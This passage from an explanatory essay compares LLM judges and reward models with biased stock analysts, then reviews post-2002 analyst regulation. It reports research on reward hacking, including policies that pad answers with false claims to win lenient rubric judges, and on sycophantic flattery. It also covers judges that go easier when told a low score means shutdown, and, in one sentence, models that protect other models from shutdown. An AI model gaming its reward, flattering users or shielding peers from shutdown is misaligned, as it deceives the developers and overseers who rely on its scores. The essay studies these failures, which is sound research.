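When only a few answers are drawn, the choice is mostly between the two common ones, and the reward model scores the better one higher. With 100 draws, the bad answer nearly always appears and gets the highest score. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers beforehand may not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is almost perfectly accurate on past data but still predicts a large benefit from an option with no real benefit. The past data contained few examples similar to that option.

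Researchers call the decline over-optimization, or reward hacking when they want to stress that the policy exploits faults in the reward. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

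They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, one for keeping the best of *n* answers and one for reinforcement learning:

> best of n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

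Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance, after which the chosen answers are worse than the initial policy's. The researchers worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

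Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy trained only on examples where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the problem. Larger policies started out better and so gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of it.

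The gold score in this experiment also came from a model, so the experiment measured how the proxies departed from their labels but not how human labels depart from what people really want, for example when raters reward flattery.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward's errors related to quality.

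Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Their theory predicts that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

> √(the smaller of log M and K)

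where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may do harm. The predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels had no errors, though for the smallest proxies a formula without the square root did almost as well.

By this formula, more data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The researchers compare reward optimization to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many options whose quality is normally distributed, which is close to the example of 16 answers. The highest of *n* normal draws also grows, on average, roughly as √(log n), so each further gain takes many more draws.

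### LLM judges as rewards

Over-optimization also occurs when an LLM judge supplies the reward by checking answers against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini (2024) as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

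A gap between two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, so the researchers drew no conclusion from its size and relied on how the scores changed over time. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by the same amount, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A stronger judge whose errors changed with the policy's style could produce that pattern, but the researchers also found that the policy's late answers had become more alike and more like templates, which fits over-optimization better.

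The damage was smaller when a random 30% to 50% of the criteria were left out at each training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The peak score hardly changed, and scores still fell by 16 to 18 points afterwards.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met as a policy trained, and asked three stronger models whether the answers really met them. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The policy's gains therefore came increasingly from answers that the judge overrated. Common errors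 included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

A better judge made a large difference. When the judge was the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria before training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Each setting had only one training run. The reference was again a panel of models, but they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

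Even the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B got worse in ways that the criteria did not cover. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the criteria. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

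## What makes a judge lenient: its relation to the rated work and its training

A policy in training can exploit only the errors its judge already makes. Some of those errors may depend on whose work the judge is grading, what the prompt reveals about the consequences of the rating, or earlier ratings in the prompt. Analysts' optimism has similar sources: their bank's clients, executives who resent a low rating, and the opinions of other analysts.

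Experiments have found a counterpart to each of these, but usually a weaker or less uniform one. Some judges favor their own answers, but about as many mark them down. Three judges became slightly more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences for the rated model, mostly on one set of test questions. The evidence is stronger that judges follow a rating in the prompt, although that inflates scores only if the rating is too high. The effect of training has mostly been inferred.

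### Judges that grade their own answers

A model that judges its own answers, or those of a related model, is the closest parallel to an affiliated analyst. Early studies counted how often such a judge preferred its own answer. This count alone can't show bias, because a strong model's answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment, an independent estimate of the answer's quality.

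Even with that correction, a judge that is only guessing can look biased toward itself. If a model got a question wrong and must choose between its own answer and a correct one, but can't tell which is right, it may pick its own half the time. A researcher who counts only its errors will then see a strong preference for its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the part of the preference that disappears with the replacement counts as self-preference.

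On a set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so its self-preference was about 23 points. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it rated its own inferior summaries lower than other models' inferior summaries, giving them probabilities of 47% and about 70% respectively.

In 37,448 comparisons, with models mostly from 2024, judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no remaining self-preference or was biased against its own answers. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining self-preference, and Qwen2.5 models showed it fairly consistently. The method may understate the bias of a judge that favors its whole model family, because a replacement answer could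 come from that family.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored all 2,000 answers out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one twice, with the order swapped, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the same model chose a particular answer when both came from other models.

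| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight of the twenty models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A fair model can have a difference of zero, but so can one that hardly judges the answers, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which almost never chose the same answer when their order was reversed. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

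These figures depend on the two scoring models, whose scores for the same answers had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts also grouped a sample of closely matched answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic pairing about 80% of the time. The baseline also can't remove a judge's preference for its own style. A judge that favors bulleted lists and writes them will choose its own answers more often, even if it can't tell who wrote them. When it compares two other models' answers, this preference helps one as much as it hurts the other, so the average stays the same. A developer whose judge has this preference gets inflated scores whether or not the judge recognizes its own answers, but the cause matters for blind judging, because removing the author's name doesn't remove the style.

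A judge's preference for models from its own family is harder to measure, because one family's answers may be better than another's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore keeps the rated model fixed and compares the support it gets from different judges. In a panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, every family tested got significantly more support from its own judge than from the others. One plausible reason is that judges favor text they can easily predict, which often includes text from related models.

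General leniency can be mistaken for favoritism of this kind. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged descriptions of what parts of a neural network do. Gemini gave higher scores than GPT-5.4 both to the descriptions written with Gemini (0.67 against 0.60, out of 1) and to those written with GPT-5.4 (0.58 against 0.48). The first gap alone would look like slight favoritism, but the second gap is larger. On a second measure, each judge did rate its own model slightly higher than the other judge did, but this didn't change the ranking.

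*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a study of ten models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports that labeling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can also bias the judge in either direction.

Affiliated analysts as a group lean towards higher ratings, but LLM judges don't lean in a common direction, so a developer has to test a particular judge before correcting for its self-preference. The mechanism probably differs too, because a model gains nothing when its own answer wins, and shared taste is enough to explain much of the self-preference that remains after the controls. In this respect, the model is more like a bank analyst who sincerely admires a client than one who inflates a rating to keep the client.

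### Telling the judge what a low score will do

Executives can retaliate against an analyst who gives a low rating. An LLM judge doesn't face retaliation, but it can be told in its prompt that a low score will harm the model it is rating. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether this changes its verdicts. Three open-weight judges marked 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four conditions. Some answers were safe, some overtly harmful, some plain refusals and some flawed or borderline. In one condition, the prompt mentioned no consequences. In the other three, the judge was told that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. Each judge rated the same answers in all four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments, so only the prompt differed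 between conditions.

The largest effect the researchers highlight concerns borderline answers from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, a fall of 9.8 points, or about 15 of 150 answers. This is the most striking of many comparisons, and such results tend to overstate the real effect for the same reason that the highest of sixteen scores does.

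Across the two safety collections, Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers marked unsafe fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons, and calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their detailed results are weaker, with 46 falls, 10 unchanged and 16 rises, and an unchanged share isn't evidence of leniency. The comparisons also reuse the same answers, judges and neutral verdicts, so they are not independent, and the calculation makes the result look more certain than it is.

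Most of the falls came from HarmBench, where the share of answers marked unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, the other collection, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. DeepSeek-R1, which had produced the 9.8-point fall after the promise of release, became stricter on all four kinds of WildGuard answers after the same promise. Averaged over both collections, the changes for each judge and prompt range from −0.3 to −2.6 points, smaller than the averages of −2.2 to −3.5 that the researchers report.

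In a third collection, of ordinary questions, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 marked flawed answers unsafe less often when the prompt mentioned consequences, by 4 to 12.5 points. But all three judges marked more refusals unsafe in every condition, though DeepSeek-R1 gave usable results for only about ten answers of each kind. Leniency therefore describes only some of the ways that mentioning consequences changed the verdicts.

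The condition that promised the model's release is the most informative. A judge that reasoned about consequences should be stricter before a model reaches millions of people, yet on HarmBench the judges were mostly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given models a habit of avoiding conflict whenever the stakes seem high. That is possible, but the judges may simply have reacted to the extra text. The neutral prompt was a single line, and each of the others added a paragraph about safety monitoring. Without a version that added an equally long paragraph about something irrelevant, we can't tell which explanation is right.

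DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers searched 4,560 of these texts for signs that it had considered the consequences, found none, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this bias. But the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is odd that none of them appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. The search may have missed part of the text.

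The experiment did not include any leading proprietary models, so it is better evidence that the effect can occur than that current judges have it. Other researchers have reported that some models protect other models from shutdown or judge their own actions too leniently, so the effect is worth testing for in stronger judges. Leaving the consequences out of the prompt is a precaution with little downside for developers.

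### Following a rating in the prompt

Analysts can see one another's ratings, and an analyst who is wrong risks less when others are wrong too. LLM judges also see earlier ratings when a system sends back a revised draft for another score and leaves the old score in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, the researchers told eight judges that each of 20 fixed answers was a revision, and gave an earlier score that they had chosen at random, so it contained no information. Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points on the five-point scale and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of answers that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

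Every earlier score in this experiment was below the pass mark, so it made the judges more severe. A high earlier score might make them more lenient, but the experiment did not test one. When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, it gave the top score of 5 a probability of 93% without an earlier score and nearly zero with one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have reacted to being told that the work had failed before, as a reader might who assumed the earlier score was genuine. On a summarization task, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring on a number.

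Earlier labels affected verdicts on real data too. People had labeled 441 messages from a messaging company by whether they broke the company's rules. When GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that an older model had mislabeled, it corrected 21.6% of them when the old label was hidden and 11.3% when it was shown. Of 167 other messages that it labeled correctly on its own, it switched 17 to a wrong label when the prompt included that label.

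Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, had 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1, read 8,868 stock analyst reports and give their own ratings. Of these reports, 72% were bullish and only 26, or 0.3%, were bearish. GPT-5.1 matched the analyst's rating on 94.6% of the full reports, and still matched it on 87.4% after the researchers deleted the opening sentence, which contained the rating. A model that always answered "bullish" would have matched 72%, so part of this agreement reflects how lopsided the ratings are. The rest of the report also argues for the analyst's rating, and a model with no other source has little basis for a different one.

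In a third version, Hu and Zhao replaced the analyst's rating with a false one. GPT-5.1 adopted the false rating in 33.5% of cases. When it saw no rating, it had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6%, so the false rating must have changed its answer in at least a fifth of cases. GPT-4.1 adopted the false rating in 48.8% of cases and Mistral 7B in 60.4%, and the average for all nineteen models was about 38%. Gemma 7B adopted it in 11.5%, no more often than it ordinarily disagreed with the analyst. A model's size had little to do with how often it adopted the false rating.

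A model that follows analysts will be too favorable whenever they are, and this is the most direct way for their leniency to reach an AI rater. Following them did not noticeably reduce GPT-5.1's accuracy, but only because its accuracy was already low. Hu and Zhao classified the shares by their later returns as bullish (30%), neutral (40%) or bearish (30%). Analysts' ratings matched these classes 33% of the time, and GPT-5.1's matched them 33% to 34% of the time, whether or not it was given the analyst's rating. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time.

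Newer judges may be harder to sway with claims of popularity. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 and found that none was biased by a claim that most people preferred one of the answers. Appeals to authority still influenced them. An analyst's rating at the top of a professional report resembles an appeal to authority more than a claim of popularity.

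### Pressures on analysts that models don't have

An analyst who offends a company's executives may lose access to them. An AI judge doesn't face this risk, because all it needs from the model it rates is the work itself. The closest case is a judge that sees only an AI agent's own account of what it did, without the files or records that could contradict it. Such a judge may be misled, as analysts may have been at Enron, but it still has no reason to rate leniently to keep access.

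AI judges have no counterpart to the career concerns and commissions that encourage analysts to be optimistic. Developers can produce a similar outcome by keeping the judges whose scores please them and dropping the rest, but then the motive is the developers'. AI judges also lack the restraints that analysts face. A lenient judge has no reputation with investors to lose, so someone else has to notice the leniency and act on it.

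### Training on people's approval

A judge's training may have made it generous even if it has no motive to be. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting habit of flattering or agreeing with the user is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistake over a correct one.

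In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

These cases show that training on approval can make a chatbot flatter the person it is talking to. The same training doesn't necessarily make a judge lenient, because the person who writes a judge's prompt is usually not the author of the work. A sycophantic judge would give a verdict that suits whoever wrote the prompt. It would be generous if the prompt suggested that its writer had also written the work and hoped for a good grade, but harsh if the prompt asked for a ruthless critic.

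Judges do give way to such hints, especially on questions with no factual answer. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added cues to judges' prompts to try to trigger sycophancy. On factual questions, the two most resistant models, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, still chose correctly about 88% of the time. On pairs of answers from four datasets of subjective preferences, accuracy ranged from 24% for Qwen2.5 7B to 58.5% for GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. Some of those errors probably reflect the difficulty of the pairs, since reasonable people disagree about them. But Qwen2.5 7B did much worse than guessing, so something must have pushed it towards the wrong answers.

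Sunkavalli's essay audit is the main evidence against the idea that training on human approval makes judges lenient toward whatever they grade. Its judges were ordinary chatbots and assistants, which developers typically train on human preferences, and nearly all of them graded more harshly than people did. Sycophancy may still explain leniency in particular settings, such as when a chatbot grades a user's own writing during a conversation.

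Skewed rating data could produce leniency without any flattery. People give chatbot answers high scores on average, as in the two collections of human ratings that Girrbach and colleagues used. A model that learns from such ratings learns that a score near 4 is normal, and the less it can tell about an answer, the more it has to rely on what is normal. Suppose it gives equal weight to its impression of an answer and to a learned average of 3.8:

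> score = 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × quality

An answer worth 2 then gets 2.9, and an answer worth 5 gets 4.4. This judge compresses the scale, and it is lenient on any batch whose average quality is below 3.8.

GPT-5 mini's inflated ratings of chief executives fit this account, but the account is still an inference from how such models learn. Researchers could test it directly by training two judges on the same answers, with the ratings raised in one training set, and comparing the judges' scores with those of trusted human graders.

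### Three models rating the same shares

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) records daily stock calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek from February to November 2026, so models can be compared with analysts at the same task. It covers 24 large companies listed in the United States, mostly in technology. Zhang counts only "buy" and "sell" calls, and the table likewise leaves "hold" ratings out of FactSet's September figures for analysts.

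| Rater | Buy and sell calls | Share that were sells |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 27.5% |
| Zhang's own calls | 833 | 0.4% |
| Analysts, S&P 500 | about 8,300 | 7.6% |

Gemini's share of sells is close to the analysts', Claude's is much lower, and DeepSeek's is more than three times as high. The companies and time horizons differ, so only the large gaps mean much. All three models had a higher share of sells than Zhang, who also chose the companies. Someone choosing shares to follow tends to pick promising ones, so the choice of companies may explain some of the models' optimism.

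The models seldom disagreed when all three made a call on the same share. In calm markets there were 100 such joint calls, and 97 of them were unanimous buys. After a fall in the market, the figure was 95.6%. The models were also right and wrong together, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their errors. Zhang converts this into the number of independent voters that would be worth as much as the three models:

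> 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The formula gives 3 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. Each model was right about 60% of the time on these joint calls. A majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had erred independently, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so adding the second and third models did not improve accuracy.

Part of this correlation arises because three raters who all choose "buy" must be right together if the share rises and wrong together if it falls, whatever their reasons. The 97% figure also overstates how much the models agree, because it covers only days when none of them chose "hold". DeepSeek made 205 sell calls, but only six joint calls in calm and falling markets combined included a sell from any model. Nearly all of DeepSeek's sells came when at least one of the other models had made no buy or sell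 call. Similarly, when analysts quietly stop covering a company they dislike, the remaining ratings overstate how much analysts agree.

Unanimous buying does not prove leniency either. In calm markets 53.2% of the shares on the list rose over the following month or so, and 61.9% did after a fall. A rater who knew nothing about the individual companies would therefore be right most often by always saying "buy". Claude's and Gemini's records in calm markets do count against them. Their calls, nearly all buys, were right only 48.1% and 49.7% of the time, slightly less often than if they had bought shares from the list at random. The gap is small, and daily calls on the same few shares overlap heavily, so it could be chance.

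The record doesn't show why the models lean towards buying. They may have learned from similar text, including analysts' reports, or they may be reacting to the same news. A panel of models can hide a shared bias, just as a consensus of analysts can. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on the most confident mistakes of Jev, a model built specifically for judging. LLMs repeated Jev's mistake in about 96% of their verdicts on those items.

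In the last weeks of the record, between 7 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, lost 19.7%. DeepSeek's share of buys dropped markedly in those months, while Claude's stayed high. Models from different developers can thus respond quite differently to the same bad news, even if they usually agree when they all make a call. With one author, 24 companies and a single sell-off, the record can't show whether DeepSeek is generally less lenient or was just the most pessimistic of the three that autumn.

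## Separating the rater from those who gain by a high rating

In 2002 and 2003, American regulators responded to analysts' optimism by separating analysts from the investment bankers who gained from high ratings. The regulators alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts' work, affected their pay and influenced which companies they covered, while analysts had helped to sell the bank's services. The extra optimism of affiliated analysts fell afterwards, at least at the banks that regulators had punished. Developers can put similar barriers around an AI judge, but most of a judge's leniency comes from what it has learned rather than from motives that a barrier could change.

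### What the reforms separated

The first of two sets of reforms was a pair of nearly identical rules from NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, which regulated their own members. The rules took effect in July 2002 and covered virtually every securities firm that dealt with the American public, according to *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004). Firms could no longer pay analysts for specific banking deals or let bankers supervise them. A rated company could check a draft report for factual errors but could not otherwise review it. Amendments in 2003 banned retaliation against analysts who criticized a banking client and barred analysts from helping to pitch for banking business.

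The second was the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which ten large firms accepted in April 2003 and two more in 2004. Together they paid more than $1.4 billion. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the firms also had to house research and banking separately, keep bankers out of decisions on which companies to cover, and let the two departments communicate only in specified circumstances. They could not base analysts' pay on banking revenue, even indirectly, or on bankers' opinions of the analysts.

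These barriers had gaps. Analysts' pay could still depend on the whole firm's profit, much of which might come from banking, and nothing stopped an analyst and a banker from talking outside the office. At one firm, the system that blocked electronic messages between the two departments failed for nearly nine months.

### Ratings before and after

Madureira collected 256,469 ratings of American shares from July 1995 to December 2003. To test for bankers' influence, he compared ratings of the same company by the ten banks in the original settlement, some of which had led a sale of the company's shares in the previous two years. Before September 2002, the odds that a new rating was a buy or strong buy were 47% higher if it came from one of those underwriters. If another bank had a 50% chance of issuing a favorable rating, the underwriter's chance was about 60%. After September 2002, he could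 no longer detect a difference.

Share prices showed a similar change. Before the reforms, when a bank that had not underwritten a share upgraded it to a favorable rating, the share rose by 2.64% more than its industry in the days around the upgrade. When an underwriter made the upgrade, the difference was only 1.29%. Investors therefore discounted underwriters' ratings, though not by enough. Six months later, the shares upgraded by non-underwriters were 3.68% ahead of their industry, while those upgraded by underwriters had no significant gain. Madureira found no such gap after the reforms, but he had only about ten months of post-reform ratings that he could follow for the full six months.

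*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings from before September 2002 with later ones, up to the end of 2004. In the later period, affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue favorable ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue unfavorable ones. In a three-grade system, this implies they rated some companies "hold" that other analysts would have rated "sell". In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Kadan concluded that the rules had only partly achieved their goal.

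The ratings also became less informative overall. Favorable ratings became more informative because they were rarer, but neutral and unfavorable ratings became less so. This may be partly because banks had renamed their ratings. Madureira cites a survey from before the reforms in which 79% of professional investors said they read "hold" as "sell". When the large banks adopted new rating systems in 2002, most of the shares they newly rated unfavorably had been rated "hold" the day before, and prices hardly reacted. Investors who already read "hold" as "sell" learned nothing new, although the change may have helped private investors who took "hold" literally.

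Barniv and colleagues (2009), whose work GAO reviewed, provide better evidence that analysts' opinions and ratings came closer together. They used analysts' own earnings forecasts to estimate what each share was worth. Before the reforms, analysts tended to give higher ratings to shares that looked worse value by this measure. This tendency began to weaken after a disclosure rule in 2000, and after the reforms, shares that looked better value tended to get higher ratings. But this evidence depends on whether analysts value shares the way the researchers assumed.

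### Did the falling market do it?

Analysts could have become less optimistic without any new rules. Share prices fell for much of 2000 to 2002, and fewer companies were selling new shares, which left banks with less business to protect. A 2006 study by Barber and colleagues, also reviewed by GAO, found that brokerages had issued as many as 35 buy ratings for every sell rating before mid-2000. The ratio began to fall about two years before the first rule took effect, and it declined steadily to three to one by June 2003.

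Madureira averaged the large banks' ratings of each company and found that the share of companies with an unfavorable average jumped from 3% to about 20% in September 2002, just after five of the banks introduced new rating systems. A gradual decline in the market can't explain such a sudden change. The jump shows that the reforms changed the ratings, but not that they removed bankers' influence, since a bank could lower all its ratings and still favor its clients.

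Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' ratings of the same companies is a better test, because bad news about a company reaches both groups. The slump in banking business is harder to rule out as an explanation. If banks inflated ratings to win deals, their incentive would have weakened when deals became scarce and returned when deals recovered. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarizes a study by Larocque, Corwin and Stegemoller that covers 1998 to 2009, long enough to include a recovery. At the twelve punished banks, affiliated analysts' extra optimism fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and was gone by the end of the period.

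A comparison between countries also counts against the market explanation. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) studied analysts whose firms had ties to companies in a merger. Their optimism fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere over the 180 days around a deal's announcement, but the results for the 90 days before it were mixed.

The same study by Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller found that affiliated analysts at other large banks stayed strongly biased, even though the industry rules of 2002 applied to them too. The punished banks had stricter barriers, but they had also paid large fines and had a disciplinary record that regulators could use against them later. Larocque attributes the difference to the punished banks having more to lose by publishing biased research. The study can't separate the effect of this threat from that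 of the stricter barriers, but it suggests that weaker barriers with little enforcement achieve little.

Pressure on analysts can also come from outside their own bank. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, including some that might later hire them. For these potential employers, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which is the pattern executives like. This pattern became stronger after the settlement.

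### Analysts at firms without investment banks

The most complete separation is for analysts to work at a firm that does no investment banking. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. After adjusting for risk, shares that independent firms rated "buy" returned 0.031 percentage points a day more than those that investment banks rated "buy", or almost 8 points a year. The gap was larger after the market peaked in March 2000, and largest for companies that had recently sold shares.

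The banks did better with their holds and sells, which outperformed those of independent firms by about 4.5 percentage points a year. Both results fit a reluctance to downgrade, because weak companies stayed among the banks' buys and those that received a lower rating tended to deserve it. The banks' analysts may therefore have been at least as skilled as the independents but slower to publish bad news. In UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*, Barber warned that the period was short and that the gap might not last under different rules.

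The settlement required the first ten firms to buy independent research for their customers. According to Fang and Yasuda (2005), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, each firm had to spend between $7.5 million and $75 million on it over five years. Fang and Yasuda point out that an unbiased opinion can still be worthless if it is mostly noise. Their results suggest that reputation can protect investors even inside a large bank. Analysts named among the best by *Institutional Investor* gave valuable buy ratings through the falling market of 2000 and 2001 and issued many more downgrades than their colleagues. The other analysts at the same banks did particularly badly.

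### The end of the settlement

The settlement's remaining special restrictions have ended. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to the banks' request to end them (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The original agreement allowed this once general rules replaced its terms. The SEC cited Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, adopted in 2015. The federal court in New York then approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook.

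Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* later that month. By Cook's account, he argued that the remaining rules were inadequate and worried especially about losing the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated.

Cook replies that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. The rule bars bankers from reviewing drafts, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it requires barriers between the departments, though each firm can decide when to use a chaperone. He also responds to Levitt's example of an analyst who improperly helped to compete for a share offering in 2014. The analyst's firm was outside the settlement, but analysts at several firms inside it had broken the rules over the same offering, and FINRA punished them all under its own rules.

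This shows that regulators can punish misconduct without the settlement. Neither the settlement nor the general rules, which applied to every firm involved, prevented the misconduct. Larocque's results give some support to Levitt, because the industry rules of the time did little at large banks that had escaped punishment. But those results end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241. Cook is also defending a rule that FINRA wrote. In 2012, GAO had instead recommended that the SEC assess whether any of the settlement's remaining terms should apply to every firm.

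FINRA may loosen its rules further. In May 2026 it planned to streamline them as far as the law allows, according to Free Writings' *FINRA Forward* (2026). It can't abolish the barriers between research and banking, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them. *Form Meets Function*, by the brokerage trade association SIFMA, proposes replacing some specific disclosures of conflicts with a standard statement that the firm may do business with the company it rates. Firms would give more detail where they judge a conflict to be material.

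### Removing a motive and removing a habit

The bias that remained at the punished banks came mainly from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts hired later showed none. At the other banks, both earlier and later hires were biased.

One explanation is that the reforms removed most of the reason to inflate ratings but did not change the habits or beliefs of analysts who had worked under the old system. Those habits and beliefs would have disappeared only as the banks replaced these analysts. Larocque suggests that changes in culture, hiring or training were responsible. Analysts from the old system may also have had personal ties to clients, or been unwilling to reverse their own past ratings. The evidence shows that some analysts remained biased under rules that were enough to prevent bias in their new colleagues, but it doesn't prove that habit was the cause.

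An LLM judge can inflate ratings as stock analysts do, but without their motive. If training has biased it towards a certain style, changing who runs it won't remove the bias, so a developer has to retrain the judge, replace it or correct its scores. Separation can still help by withholding information that triggers a bias and by limiting the influence of people who do gain from a high score.

### Hiding the author and the stakes

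An AI judge can work with less information than a stock analyst, who has to know which company is being rated. An evaluator can remove from the judge's input the name of the model that wrote an answer, any mention of the consequences of a low score, and any earlier score.

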